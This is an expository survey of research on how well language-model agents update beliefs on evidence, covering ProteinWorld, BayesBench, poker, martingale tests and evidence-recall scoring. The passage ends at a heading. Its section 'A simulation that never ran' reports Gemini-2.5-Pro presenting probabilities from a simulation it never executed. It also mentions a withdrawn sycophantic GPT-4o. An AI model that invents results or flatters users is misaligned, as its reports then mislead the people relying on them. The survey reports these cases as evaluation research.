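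Without reasoning, all five models tested ended up giving the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than the ideal agent did. The models were Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, Phi-4, Gemma-4-31B-it, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B. The older models did no better than random guessing.

With reasoning turned on, the three newer models kept their KL divergence close to zero however many experiments they had seen. Gemma-4-31B-it matched the ideal agent throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut short when a model reached its reasoning limit. Models often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models write), which would require a lot of computation for an agent that updates its beliefs after every experiment.

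### Playing 20 Questions

Filbry and colleagues also had the models play 20 Questions with 40 animals as the answers. Nobody can list every animal or every yes/no question in advance, so the researchers took the likelihoods from the model instead of fixing them themselves. For each animal on the model's current list, they asked the model how probable each answer would be on its own, such as a "yes" to "Does it swim?" for a capybara. They multiplied these probabilities together and compared the result with the model's judgement of how well the animal fitted all the answers at once.

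The "correct" posterior in this game therefore depends on the model's own beliefs, as it does for the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. A perfectly consistent model may still never guess the animal, so the researchers also tracked the probability the model gave to the right animal.

Without reasoning, the models again scored at least 30 points below the ideal agent, and the weaker ones almost never found the animal. Reasoning helped all three newer models, though less than in ProteinWorld. The best of them, Gemma-4-31B-it, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

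BED-LLM, a framework for this kind of task, prompts the model only for the probability of a given answer for a given animal, and combines these probabilities in ordinary software. Its developers found that this worked better than leaving the model to update its own beliefs. Filbry and colleagues repeated the comparison with three newer reasoning models, which they told to follow the same procedure in their own reasoning. The models identified the animal about as often as with the framework, and sometimes more often. The researchers still recommend that an agent keep an explicit record of its beliefs, so that they stay consistent across chats and a person can inspect them.

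### A simulation that never ran

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on one another in complicated ways and experiments give noisy results. No formula gives the exact posterior, so the researchers estimated it by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random samples and counting how often they fit the evidence.

Gemini-2.5-Pro set up this problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation. It had no way to run code. It described the simulation anyway, then reported probabilities as if they had come out of it. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it fell back on rough approximations. Given a Python environment, it wrote a correct program, drew a million samples for each protein, and came very close to the right answer. The table shows its posteriors after two experiments in one small world, next to those of an agent that ignores the evidence and keeps the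 equal priors:

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code | Evidence ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 | 0.25 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 | 0.25 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 | 0.25 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 | 0.25 |
| TVD from correct | 0 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
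| KL from correct | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Without code, Gemini would have done better on both measures by ignoring the evidence. Its attempt with the invented simulation was worse by TVD because it misplaced more probability, while the approximation was worse by KL divergence because it ruled out two proteins that together deserved a probability of 0.42. Gemini had argued that those two proteins could not have produced one of the results, when they were only less likely to. Over the full set of runs, Gemini also had a high KL divergence without code and matched the ideal agent with it.

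The invented simulation is the more worrying failure for readers of an agent's report. They can check the steps behind an arithmetic error, but here the conclusion rests on an observation that doesn't exist. An evaluator can catch this by checking whether the work log contains a tool call that matches the claimed result.

It's unclear how common the failure is. The researchers saw only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, because Google doesn't release the full text. In the same situation, Gemma-4-31B-it noticed that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation.

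### Evidence that arrives over a conversation

ProteinWorld's prompt repeats all the results so far each time it asks for a posterior. In practice, an agent often gets its evidence one piece at a time over a long conversation. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave evidence this way to seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download): LLaMA 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. They asked multiple-choice questions during the conversation and read off the probability the model gave to each option, without letting it reason first.

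In the simplest task, the model watches 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after *t* flips with *h* heads is

(1 + *h*) / (2 + *t*)

If all biases of a coin are considered equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip after 15 heads in 20 flips is 16/22, or about 0.73. The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1.

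The larger models may have been choosing the best answer rather than overestimating the coin's bias. The prompt was "Predict the next flip", and the model had to answer with one letter. If heads has a probability of 0.73, the best prediction is heads every time, so a model could sensibly give "heads" a probability near 1. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities can depend on the format of the question. They also found that the smaller models gave visibly different estimates when they saw the same flips all at once, which should make no difference to a Bayesian.

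Another task required the model to use one belief to form a second. The model saw 50 film ratings from an unknown user and had to infer which of four types the user belonged to, then predict the user's rating of another film. The researchers replaced the titles with codes so that the model had to rely on the ratings. Larger models were better at identifying the type but worse at predicting the rating. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, the TVD fell from 0.61 to 0.47 for the type and rose from 0.37 to 0.66 for the rating. For LLaMA, it fell from 0.61 to 0.45 for the type and rose from 0.28 to 0.53 for the rating.

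The models had only each type's average rating for a film, while the Bayesian reference used the full distribution of ratings, so some gap was inevitable. That doesn't explain why the gap grew with model size. The larger models may have put most of their probability on one rating, as they did with one side of the coin.

Two other tasks used ordinary language, where nobody can compute an exact posterior. They show what an evaluator misses by scoring only the last answer. In one, models judged who was at fault in 100 disputes from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. The models either read the facts in order or received them from a simulated version of the original poster.

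Models that talked to the poster gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault, especially early on, before the most relevant facts came out. The larger models had reduced this bias by the final turn. For most models, the average final error didn't show the remaining bias, because conversation made them less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster wasn't. But a model could already have given bad advice before the final turn. LLaMA 3B told one apologetic poster, whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, that they had done nothing wrong.

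The other task was medical triage, where the model judged how urgent a patient's symptoms were. Five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 0.05 to 0.17 lower after a conversation with a patient who described the symptoms accurately than after reading the same symptoms.

### Reading an opponent's moves

Evidence is harder to interpret in card games, because a player has to work out what an opponent's move reveals. In Kuhn poker, which has only a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the queen knows that the opponent has the jack or the king, each with a probability of 0.5. Suppose the player checks and the opponent bets. An opponent who follows the equilibrium strategy, which no other strategy can exploit, always bets with the king here and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. The bet is therefore three times as likely with the king as with the jack,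 so the probability of the king rises to 0.75.

Kingston and colleagues applied this idea to Kuhn poker and four other small games of hidden information: Leduc poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and Dark Hex. They tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, OLMo-2-13B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407, none of which is a reasoning model. At each decision, the model chose a move and then, in a separate call, stated its belief about what the opponent was hiding. The researchers computed the correct belief on the assumption that the opponent played the equilibrium strategy. The table gives the average TVD from that belief, with the range across the three models:

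| Belief | All decisions | After the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.250–0.288 | 0.420–0.428 |
| Starting belief, never updated | 0.167–0.180 | 0.417–0.491 |
| Equal probability for every possibility | 0.342–0.353 | 0.450–0.511 |

The figures for all decisions overstate the models' performance, because at the first decision of a hand there is often nothing to learn yet and the starting belief is correct. Once the opponent's moves had provided evidence, the models' beliefs were about as far from the correct ones as the starting belief was. In Kuhn poker, Qwen kept its starting belief. Elsewhere the models often changed their beliefs, but with little overall benefit. For example, Qwen's beliefs in Leduc poker were a little closer to the correct ones than the starting belief was (0.29 versus 0.36), but Mistral's in Kuhn poker were further away (0.46 versus 0.36).

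Kingston and colleagues added the breakdown by decision after peer review and call it exploratory. The reference belief is also exact for only one of the four opponents each model faced. Another opponent always bet, so its bets carried no information, and a player who knew this would have been right not to update. But the prompt set out the update in three steps and told the models to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit, so there was little reason for them not to update.

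The models' moves were only loosely related to their stated beliefs. In games where a model's moves depended on the situation, Qwen chose a move that was best given its stated belief 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral did so 17 points more often, and OLMo did so slightly less often than chance. The prompt for the move didn't describe the opponent, so the models may have assumed a different one. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that an agent acts on the belief it reports.

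### Why the results differ

The near-perfect scores in ProteinWorld and the poor ones in poker come from very different conditions. Among these conditions, reasoning has the strongest evidence of an effect on scores, because Filbry and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks with and without it. They tested code execution the same way, but with only one model. The models in BayesBench had to answer with a single letter, and Kingston and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so these results are best compared with Filbry and colleagues' results without reasoning, which were also poor.

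Using newer models isn't enough to solve the problem. The LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5 models date from 2024, but Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, both from 2026, also did badly in ProteinWorld when they couldn't reason.

The tasks also differ in how much the model has to work out. ProteinWorld's prompt gives every probability, so the model only has to combine them. In the games, the likelihoods depend on the opponent's strategy, which the model has to work out. The Liar's Dice prompt, at about 460 words, is too short to list a strategy for a game with 24,576 distinct situations. Working out likelihoods is probably harder than combining them, but these studies can't show how much harder, because none of them gave a reasoning model a task with unstated likelihoods and an independently computed posterior. Kingston and colleagues are now running a larger study that includes reasoning models with about 30 billion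 parameters.

For now, an evaluator should test an agent with the same reasoning settings and tools that it will have in use. A model that has to answer at once may score much lower than it would if it could run code. Testing an agent with tools it won't have in use is riskier, because an agent that passes with a Python environment may invent a simulation when it can't run code.

### Where the likelihoods come from

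In real investigations, the likelihoods are rarely known. Without the team's figures for the timing test, the agent in the nightly-job example has to estimate how often a busy machine produces a slow reading. If it guesses 5% instead of 20%, the likelihood ratio becomes 16 and the posterior rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes the agent far too confident even if its arithmetic is correct.

ProteinWorld also gives the agent a complete list of hypotheses, one of which is certain to be true. An agent investigating a slow program has to think of the possible causes itself. If it never considers that someone restarted the server, it won't assign that explanation any probability, however carefully it updates its beliefs. The agent also has to judge whether repeated readings are independent, which the rules of ProteinWorld specify.

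A near-zero distance from the correct posterior therefore shows that an agent can do the calculation once someone has described the evidence in numbers. It is only weak evidence of how well the agent would describe messy evidence itself.

Evaluators usually can't compute the exact posterior for more realistic tasks. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes agents that choose batches of experiments. An LLM judge estimated the agents' beliefs at each stage from their reasoning. The researchers then checked whether those beliefs moved more than a rational agent's would, and found that the models overreacted to new data. Gemma underreacted when it had to identify Xylocorein without reasoning, so a result from an invented world may not even predict the direction of an agent's errors in a real one. Without a correct posterior for each experiment,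 however, the biochemical study can detect only a general tendency, not which of an agent's conclusions went too far.

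## Tests that use only the model's own stated beliefs

In the nightly-job example, the team knows the timing test's error rates, so an evaluator can calculate that one slow reading should raise the agent's belief from 0.2 to 0.5. Nobody has such figures for most real evidence, but the evaluator can ask the agent how probable the evidence would be under each explanation. The agent's answers give a likelihood ratio, which determines how far its belief should move. The evaluator can also test the agent without asking for likelihoods, by checking whether its beliefs drift in a predictable direction over many questions, since a rational agent's beliefs would not.

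### Checking an update against the agent's own likelihood ratio

Take two rival explanations for the same evidence. Comparing just two saves the evaluator from having to list all the others. In logarithms, with the prior moved to the left-hand side, the odds form of Bayes' theorem becomes

log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio

The left-hand side is the update the agent made, and the right-hand side is the update implied by its own stated beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* collects many such pairs from one model and computes the correlation between the two sides, called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC).

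The researchers used the probabilities a model assigns to different continuations of a text. In one item, the conversation has been about literary styles. The prior is the probability that the model continues "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen, compared with William Shakespeare. The likelihoods are the probabilities it assigns, after reading each author's name, to a statement that the speaker likes reading social observers. The posterior is the probability it assigns to an author's name after reading that statement. Each probability came from a separate run, so the model couldn't adjust one to fit another.

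GPT-4o wrote the items in ten categories, which gave 6,460 comparisons per model. The models were all pre-trained only, which means that nobody had yet trained them to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The table shows the largest model from each of the five families:

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
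| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models were generally more coherent. Across all the models tested, the BCC correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of parameter count.

### Why the slope matters

An agent can have a high BCC even if its updates are the wrong size. Suppose an agent always moves its log odds half as far as its own likelihood ratio requires. This multiplies its odds by the square root of the ratio instead of the full ratio. After one slow reading, which has a ratio of 4, its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.33 instead of 0.5.

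If an evaluator plots this agent's actual updates against the expected ones, all the points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is a perfect 1. An agent that moves its log odds twice as far as it should also gets 1. The two differ only in the slope of the line, which is 0.5 for the timid agent and 2 for the rash one. A correct reasoner has a slope of 1. (The slope corresponds to *c* in Grether's model, provided the agent gives its prior the right weight.)

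The slopes reported in the 2025 study ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, so the models updated less than their own stated beliefs implied, though part of the shortfall may come from scatter. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the actual updates to the spread of the expected ones. The Llama model's correlation was 0.74, so its slope would have been only 0.74 even if its updates had been as widely spread as expected. Its actual slope of 0.46 implies a spread about 62% of the expected one, so its updates were too small, but by less than the slope suggests.

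The researchers don't know why the slopes were so low. The slope was lowest for the evidence whose text the models assigned the lowest probability, which may mean the measurement works badly for long or unusual sentences. The researchers also warn that the probability of a string of words may not reflect the belief a model would act on.

Measuring the average error instead of the correlation would detect an agent whose updates are too small, but it has a worse flaw. If a model gives every word the same probability, its expected and actual updates are both zero, so its error is zero even though it has learned nothing. The researchers suspect that this flaw explains why Fluri and colleagues, who used an error measure in 2023, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

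### Updates that nobody can predict

The BCC needs a likelihood for every piece of evidence. Another family of tests needs only the beliefs before and after.

Suppose an agent puts the probability that the code change is at fault at 0.2 but expects to put it at 0.3 once the test is done. It then already has a reason to believe 0.3, and it should say 0.3 now. With the team's figures, a slow reading turns up 32% of the time and takes a correct reasoner to 0.5. A fast reading turns up 68% of the time and takes it to 0.059. The average is

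0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.059 = 0.2

which is where it started. A fall is more likely than a rise, but the rise is bigger, and the two cancel out. In general, for a rational agent whose current belief is *p*,

E[later belief | current belief = *p*] = *p*

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test. They collect a model's beliefs on many questions before and after it reasons, then fit a straight line:

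change in belief = *M* × earlier belief + constant

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. Suppose beliefs that start at 0.7 rise to 0.8 on average, and beliefs that start at 0.3 fall to 0.2. The average change rises from −0.1 to +0.1 as the starting belief rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so *M* = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The model ends up leaning more strongly towards whatever it leaned towards at the start. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment and compare it to confirmation bias in people. If the beliefs had instead moved towards the middle, to 0.6 and 0.4, the score would have been −0.5, which suggests that the model gives too much weight to new information or too little to its earlier view.

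A rational agent scores zero on average, but so do some irrational ones, so a low score doesn't show that the agent responded to its evidence. An agent that never changes its mind scores zero because there is no change to predict. An agent whose beliefs all rise by 0.1 whatever the evidence also scores zero, because the constant term absorbs the rise.

### How often models entrench

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and used a paper's abstract and reviews to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept it. They either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. In some runs the models received no special instruction. In others they were told either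 to think critically about their first opinion or to argue only for it.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instruction had a positive score. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. If beliefs drift away from 0.5 at these rates, six steps move a belief of 0.6 to about 0.62 on a forecast and 0.68 on a contested opinion. Debate gave weaker results. On forecasts, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

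Telling a model to think critically barely helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. The instruction to argue for the first opinion should have produced the strongest entrenchment, and the average did rise to 0.082. But this instruction also produced the only three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning, all on the paper decisions, and those for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were significantly below zero. Either the instruction had the opposite effect on those papers, or the score measured something other than entrenchment.

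### Entrenchment or a cautious first answer

A positive score can also come from a cautious first answer followed by good evidence. For example, two forecasters might both raise their probability from 0.7 to 0.8 on one group of claims and lower it from 0.3 to 0.2 on another. For the entrenched forecaster, 70% of the claims in the first group turn out to be true, so the first answer was right and the increase in confidence was unjustified. For the cautious forecaster, 80% turn out to be true. This forecaster knew enough to say 0.8 at the start but hedged, and reached that figure only after looking into the question properly.

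Both forecasters have a Martingale Score of 0.5, and both violate the martingale property because their updates were predictable. But the entrenched forecaster's final answer is wrong, while the cautious one's first answer is wrong and its final answer is right. The Brier score can distinguish them once the outcomes are known. After reasoning, the entrenched forecaster's score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22, and the cautious one's improves from 0.17 to 0.16.

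A language model has good reason to resemble the cautious forecaster. It gives its first answer before it has worked anything out, so that answer should ideally be hedged and become firmer as the model reasons. Some of the results fit this reading, because updates in the study tended slightly to move towards the truth. Other results point to entrenchment. In forecasting, the setups with larger scores also had worse Brier scores, and a setup with a score of 0.04 typically did worse than always answering 50%. That comparison is between setups, so it can't show that entrenchment caused the errors, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate the same link for paper decisions. Caution and entrenchment probably both contribute, but the score can't be used to work out how much each does.

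It is also unclear whose beliefs the study measured, because the models didn't state probabilities. Instead, an LLM judge, GPT-4o, read each model's reasoning and filled in a probability after each step. It was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including an initial belief before the first step. The score may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to one-sided arguments. Two human raters who did the same task on small samples agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they were also judging the reasoning from outside.

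### Comparing movement with learning

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a different check in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). An agent whose beliefs swing a lot should end up much more certain. If it doesn't, many of the swings were unwarranted.

For a claim that is either true or false, movement is the sum of the squared changes in the agent's probability *p*. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For a rational agent, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. This follows from the martingale property and holds for any kind of evidence, so the evaluator doesn't need a likelihood.

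Suppose an agent's belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.5. The movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and the uncertainty hasn't fallen. The agent may still have updated correctly, since a slow reading with a likelihood ratio of 4 followed by a fast one with a likelihood ratio of ¼ would justify both changes.

Two slow readings would have taken the same reasoner from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.94, with a movement of 0.11 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.19. After one slow reading, the second is also slow 68% of the time. When the two paths are weighted by how often they occur, movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.13. A single path therefore proves nothing, so the evaluator has to average over many.

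In the nightly-job case, where the agent starts at 0.2 and sees one reading, the test grades different ways of responding as follows:

| Report after a slow reading | Report after a fast reading | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.06 (correct) | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.232 | 0.160 | +0.072 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.032 | −0.022 |
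| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Excess movement is positive for the agent that treats the test as decisive and negative for the agent whose belief moves too little. The agent in the last row ignores the reading and still passes, as it does on the Martingale Score.

### When noise looks like over-reaction

Both tests assume that the evaluator knows the agent's beliefs exactly. A judge who infers those beliefs from the agent's reasoning will make errors, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* shows that these errors make a rational agent appear to overreact.

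Suppose an agent holds a steady belief of 0.5, and the judge reads it as 0.55 at one step and 0.45 at the next. The belief seems to have moved when nothing happened. If the judge's errors are independent and have a variance of σ², they add 2σ² to the movement at every step. They also push the Martingale Score down, because a reading that is too high is usually followed by a lower one. For a rational agent, the expected score becomes

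*M* = −σ² / (variance of the true beliefs + σ²)

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, *M* is about −0.06. The average score for forecasts in He and colleagues' study is positive and smaller in magnitude. Independent errors therefore can't explain their positive scores, and may have hidden some of the entrenchment. But their judge filled in all the steps of a run together, so its errors may well not have been independent.

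Each test has a proposed correction for noise. The correction for the Martingale Score uses the belief from one step earlier to predict the change, because the error in that belief is unrelated to the errors in the later readings. The correction for movement estimates the noise from how often consecutive changes reverse each other, then subtracts it. For a simulated agent that updated perfectly but had noise added to its beliefs, the uncorrected Martingale Score was −0.035 and excess movement was +0.024. After correction, neither differed significantly from zero.

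The movement correction probably makes the test understate over-reaction. An agent that updates too far on one result and moves back on the next produces the same reversals as noise, so the correction removes some of the over-reaction along with the noise.

### Over-reaction to laboratory data

With these corrections, the researchers found strong over-reaction. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 as agents searching for the best protein, catalyst or chemical reaction in published datasets. In each of ten rounds, an agent proposed a small batch of candidates and received their measured results from a lookup table. GPT-5-mini read the agent's reasoning in each round and estimated how likely the agent thought each ingredient was to belong to the best candidate.

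Pooled over models and datasets, excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score was negative at every step. The first results produced the biggest change, roughly three times the size of later ones. A handful of measurements seem to have replaced most of what the agents had believed beforehand.

In other versions, the researchers replaced the chemical names with generic labels, or removed the chemistry altogether so that the agents were choosing between cars, trees and animals. The agents over-reacted to a similar degree each time, so the fault doesn't depend on how much an agent knows about chemistry.

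A judge that consistently exaggerates would still be a problem, because the corrections deal only with random errors. If GPT-5-mini turns a mild preference into a probability of 0.9, an agent that moves from one mild preference to the opposite one will appear to swing between extremes. The estimated beliefs were overconfident compared with the true results, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents or the judge caused this.

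The same pattern also appeared in beliefs inferred from the agents' choices of candidates. This supports the result, but choices can also exaggerate how strongly an agent holds a belief. An agent that slightly favours one ingredient may sensibly put it in every candidate of a batch.

The study also reports that the agents mostly proposed candidates close to those already in their prompts, although they mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning logs. When the researchers removed the table of past results and gave two of the models access to the data only through a statistical tool, the agents chose much more uncertain candidates. Their apparent over-reaction to results may therefore be partly a tendency to favour whatever appears in the prompt. If an agent favours a candidate merely because it appears in a table, its choice isn't based on the evidence from the measurement.

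### Smaller updates as a game goes on

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) applied the BCC to models playing games against opponents with hidden information. In the simplest game, the opponent is one of two types, and each type plays action A with its own fixed probability. If the first type plays A 70% of the time and the second 30%, each A, whether the first or the tenth, should multiply the odds that the opponent is the first type by 7/3.

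In this version, the expected updates come from the rules of the game instead of the model's own likelihoods. This makes it closer to the tests with a computable answer, and a model can't pass it just by being consistent with itself.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They measured each belief by asking the model directly and by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the hidden fact from the model's internal activity while it is choosing a move. In most of the games, the probe was more accurate than the model's own statement.

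Early in a game, the beliefs read from the probe were much more coherent than the stated ones. The BCC of the probed beliefs then fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the simple game, and by the third turn in a version of Kuhn poker and in The Chameleon, a word game with a hidden impostor. For Llama in the simple game, the slope started near 1 and then fell below it, so updates that had been about the right size became too small.

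Under-updating late in a game may do less harm than a low slope suggests. After seven As and three Bs, the correct probability of the first type is 0.967, and another A should raise it to 0.986. A model that stays at 0.967 has a slope of zero but is wrong by only about two percentage points. However, the probe could recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activity more easily than those in between. A correct reasoner gives every move equal weight, so a model that has partly lost track of the middle of a long game could misjudge its opponent badly.

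The probe is also a separate trained system, and the model doesn't necessarily use the beliefs read from it, even when they are coherent. In about 95% of the simple games, the best response to the probe's reading would have earned more than the model's own moves.

### How the measurement can set the size of an update

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder et al., 2025) presents an agent that invents hypotheses about a dataset, tests them with code, and pursues lines of inquiry that produce surprising results. To decide which results are surprising, the system measures GPT-4o's belief in each hypothesis before and after the experiment. It asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, then shows it the results and asks 30 more times.

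The system doesn't take the second set of answers as the new belief. It treats each answer as if it were a coin flip and pools both sets. If *k* of the 30 answers were "true" before the results and *m* were "true" afterwards, then

belief before = (1 + *k*) / 32

belief after = (1 + *k* + *m*) / 62

Suppose GPT-4o answers "true" 24 times before the experiment and 7 times after it. Most people would call this drop from 80% to 23% a change of mind. The formula gives a belief of 0.78 before the experiment and 0.52 after it. The system counts a surprise only when the belief reaches or crosses 0.5, so it records no surprise here.

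The formula gives the prior answers and the later ones equal weight, however strong the experiment was. Pooling counts the prior twice if the later answers already combine it with the results, but restores it if the later answers reflect only the results. An evaluator who knew only the two final beliefs couldn't tell which had happened.

Repeated yes-or-no answers can also exaggerate a belief, for the same reason as the coin predictions in BayesBench. A model that assigns a hypothesis a 70% probability may answer "true" all 30 times, and a small shift from 60% to 40% could change all 30 answers from "true" to "false".

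Agarwal and colleagues wanted a method to guide exploration, not to grade belief updating. The method worked well for that purpose, since about two-thirds of the findings it flagged as surprising also surprised human raters with advanced degrees. But a measured update depends on the formula used to calculate it as well as on the model.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies that measured the direction of the error reached different conclusions:

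| Study | Where the beliefs came from | What the models responded to | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* | Probabilities of words | A statement in the text | Under-updating |
| He and colleagues | An LLM judge | Mainly their own reasoning | Entrenchment |
| *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* | An LLM judge, and the agents' choices | Experimental results | Over-reaction |
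| Sobotka and colleagues | A probe, and stated beliefs | An opponent's moves | Updates that shrink over time |

The choice of model is probably not the main reason the studies' results differ. The five models in the biochemical study all over-reacted, and most of He and colleagues' models entrenched to a similar degree, though DeepSeek R1, the only one trained to reason at length, entrenched less. Results therefore vary less between models in the same study than between studies. But the main experiments have no models in common, and a small pre-trained model from 2024 or earlier may well update differently from an agent built on GPT-5.4.

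The source of the evidence explains more of the difference. In their step-by-step runs, He and colleagues gave the model no new information while it was thinking, and they left responses to outside evidence for later work. The biochemical agents received new measurements every round. Both results can be true of the same model, which might become more committed to an opinion as it thinks and then abandon it after receiving a few data points.

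Whether an agent over-reacts or under-reacts can also depend on the strength of the evidence. The biochemical study cites experiments in which people over-reacted to weak evidence and under-reacted to strong evidence, and others in which language models also over-reacted to weak evidence. For example, an agent that treats every favourable result as having a likelihood ratio of 3 would over-update when the true ratio is 1.5 and under-update when it is 10. A study of this agent would find over-reaction if most of the evidence was weak and under-reaction if most of it was strong.

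A user's opinion is weak evidence. If a colleague who is right 60% of the time blames the code change, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the agent should raise its probability that the change is at fault from 0.2 to 0.27. An agent that goes to 0.5 to be agreeable is right to update but updates too much. The Martingale Score may not detect this error. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o so sycophantic that the company withdrew it. He et al. had tested that version without special instructions, and it scored 0.016 on forecasts and 0.070 on contested opinions. The version from early May scored 0.002 and 0.067. The prompts weren't identical, but the difference was probably small because no user stated an opinion in these tasks.

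The measurement method also changes the results. Sobotka and colleagues got different levels of coherence from one model in one game, depending on whether they asked the model or used the probe. Settling the dispute would take an experiment that gives the same models both weak and strong evidence on the same tasks and measures each belief in several ways. Until then, claims that language models over-update or under-update are too general to rely on.

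### Coherent but wrong

A model can pass these tests and still be wrong about what its evidence means. For example, the agent that thinks a busy machine gives slow readings 5% of the time, instead of 20%, raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.8 when it should raise it only to 0.5. Its BCC and slope are still perfect.

The martingale tests would catch this particular mistake over many cases if the evaluator checked the average belief or excess movement. The agent expects a slow reading 20% of the time but gets one 32% of the time, so its average belief rises from 0.2 to 0.29.

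However, these tests don't catch every mistake. If an agent reads the timing test backwards, its belief that the code change caused the slowdown might drop to 0.06 after a slow reading and rise to 0.27 after a fast one. The agent would still pass, because its average belief after a single reading is about 0.2 and its movement matches its fall in uncertainty. An evaluator who later learned which slowdowns the code change had caused would give this agent an average Brier score of 0.21, which is worse than the 0.16 for an agent that never looked at the test.

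## Tasks where the evidence each conclusion needs is known

An agent can pass the consistency tests without looking at the evidence its conclusion depends on. An evaluator can check for this by listing in advance the observations a conclusion requires, then searching the work log for them. The evaluator doesn't need to know what the agent was thinking. In the nightly-job example, establishing that the change slowed the program takes at least one running time each for the old and new versions on the same machine. An agent that timed only the new version and blamed the change without hedging has made an unsupported claim, and if the change was at fault, the agent guessed luckily. This method can catch a lucky guess in a single run, while Brier scores reveal lucky guessing only over many cases.

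### Deriving the list from a deliberate fault

If the evaluator breaks a system on purpose, the list follows from the fault. Kwok and colleagues took working data pipelines, introduced one of 21 kinds of fault, such as a renamed column, and reran them. Software then recorded which objects lay on the path from the fault to the wrong figure, so nobody had to write the list by hand. They score an agent by its evidence recall:

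evidence recall = objects on the path that the agent opened / all objects on the path

They count a correct answer with a recall below 0.5 as a lucky guess. This threshold is lenient. The path for the outdated exchange rates has three objects, including the faulty table, so an agent that opened only the other two would pass.

An agent can also get perfect recall by opening every object. Kwok and colleagues therefore also report precision, the share of opened objects that are on the path. An agent that opens 30 objects, including all three on the path, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. The lucky-guess count ignores precision, so this agent's answer would not be counted as a lucky guess.

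The researchers also used the evidence measure to train an agent. On a matched set of held-out tasks, the share of its correct diagnoses that had enough evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. The first increase may only mean that the agent learned to open more of the right objects, because that is what the measure counts. The gain in accuracy is more convincing, although the training also selected for correct answers.

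### Lists written by people

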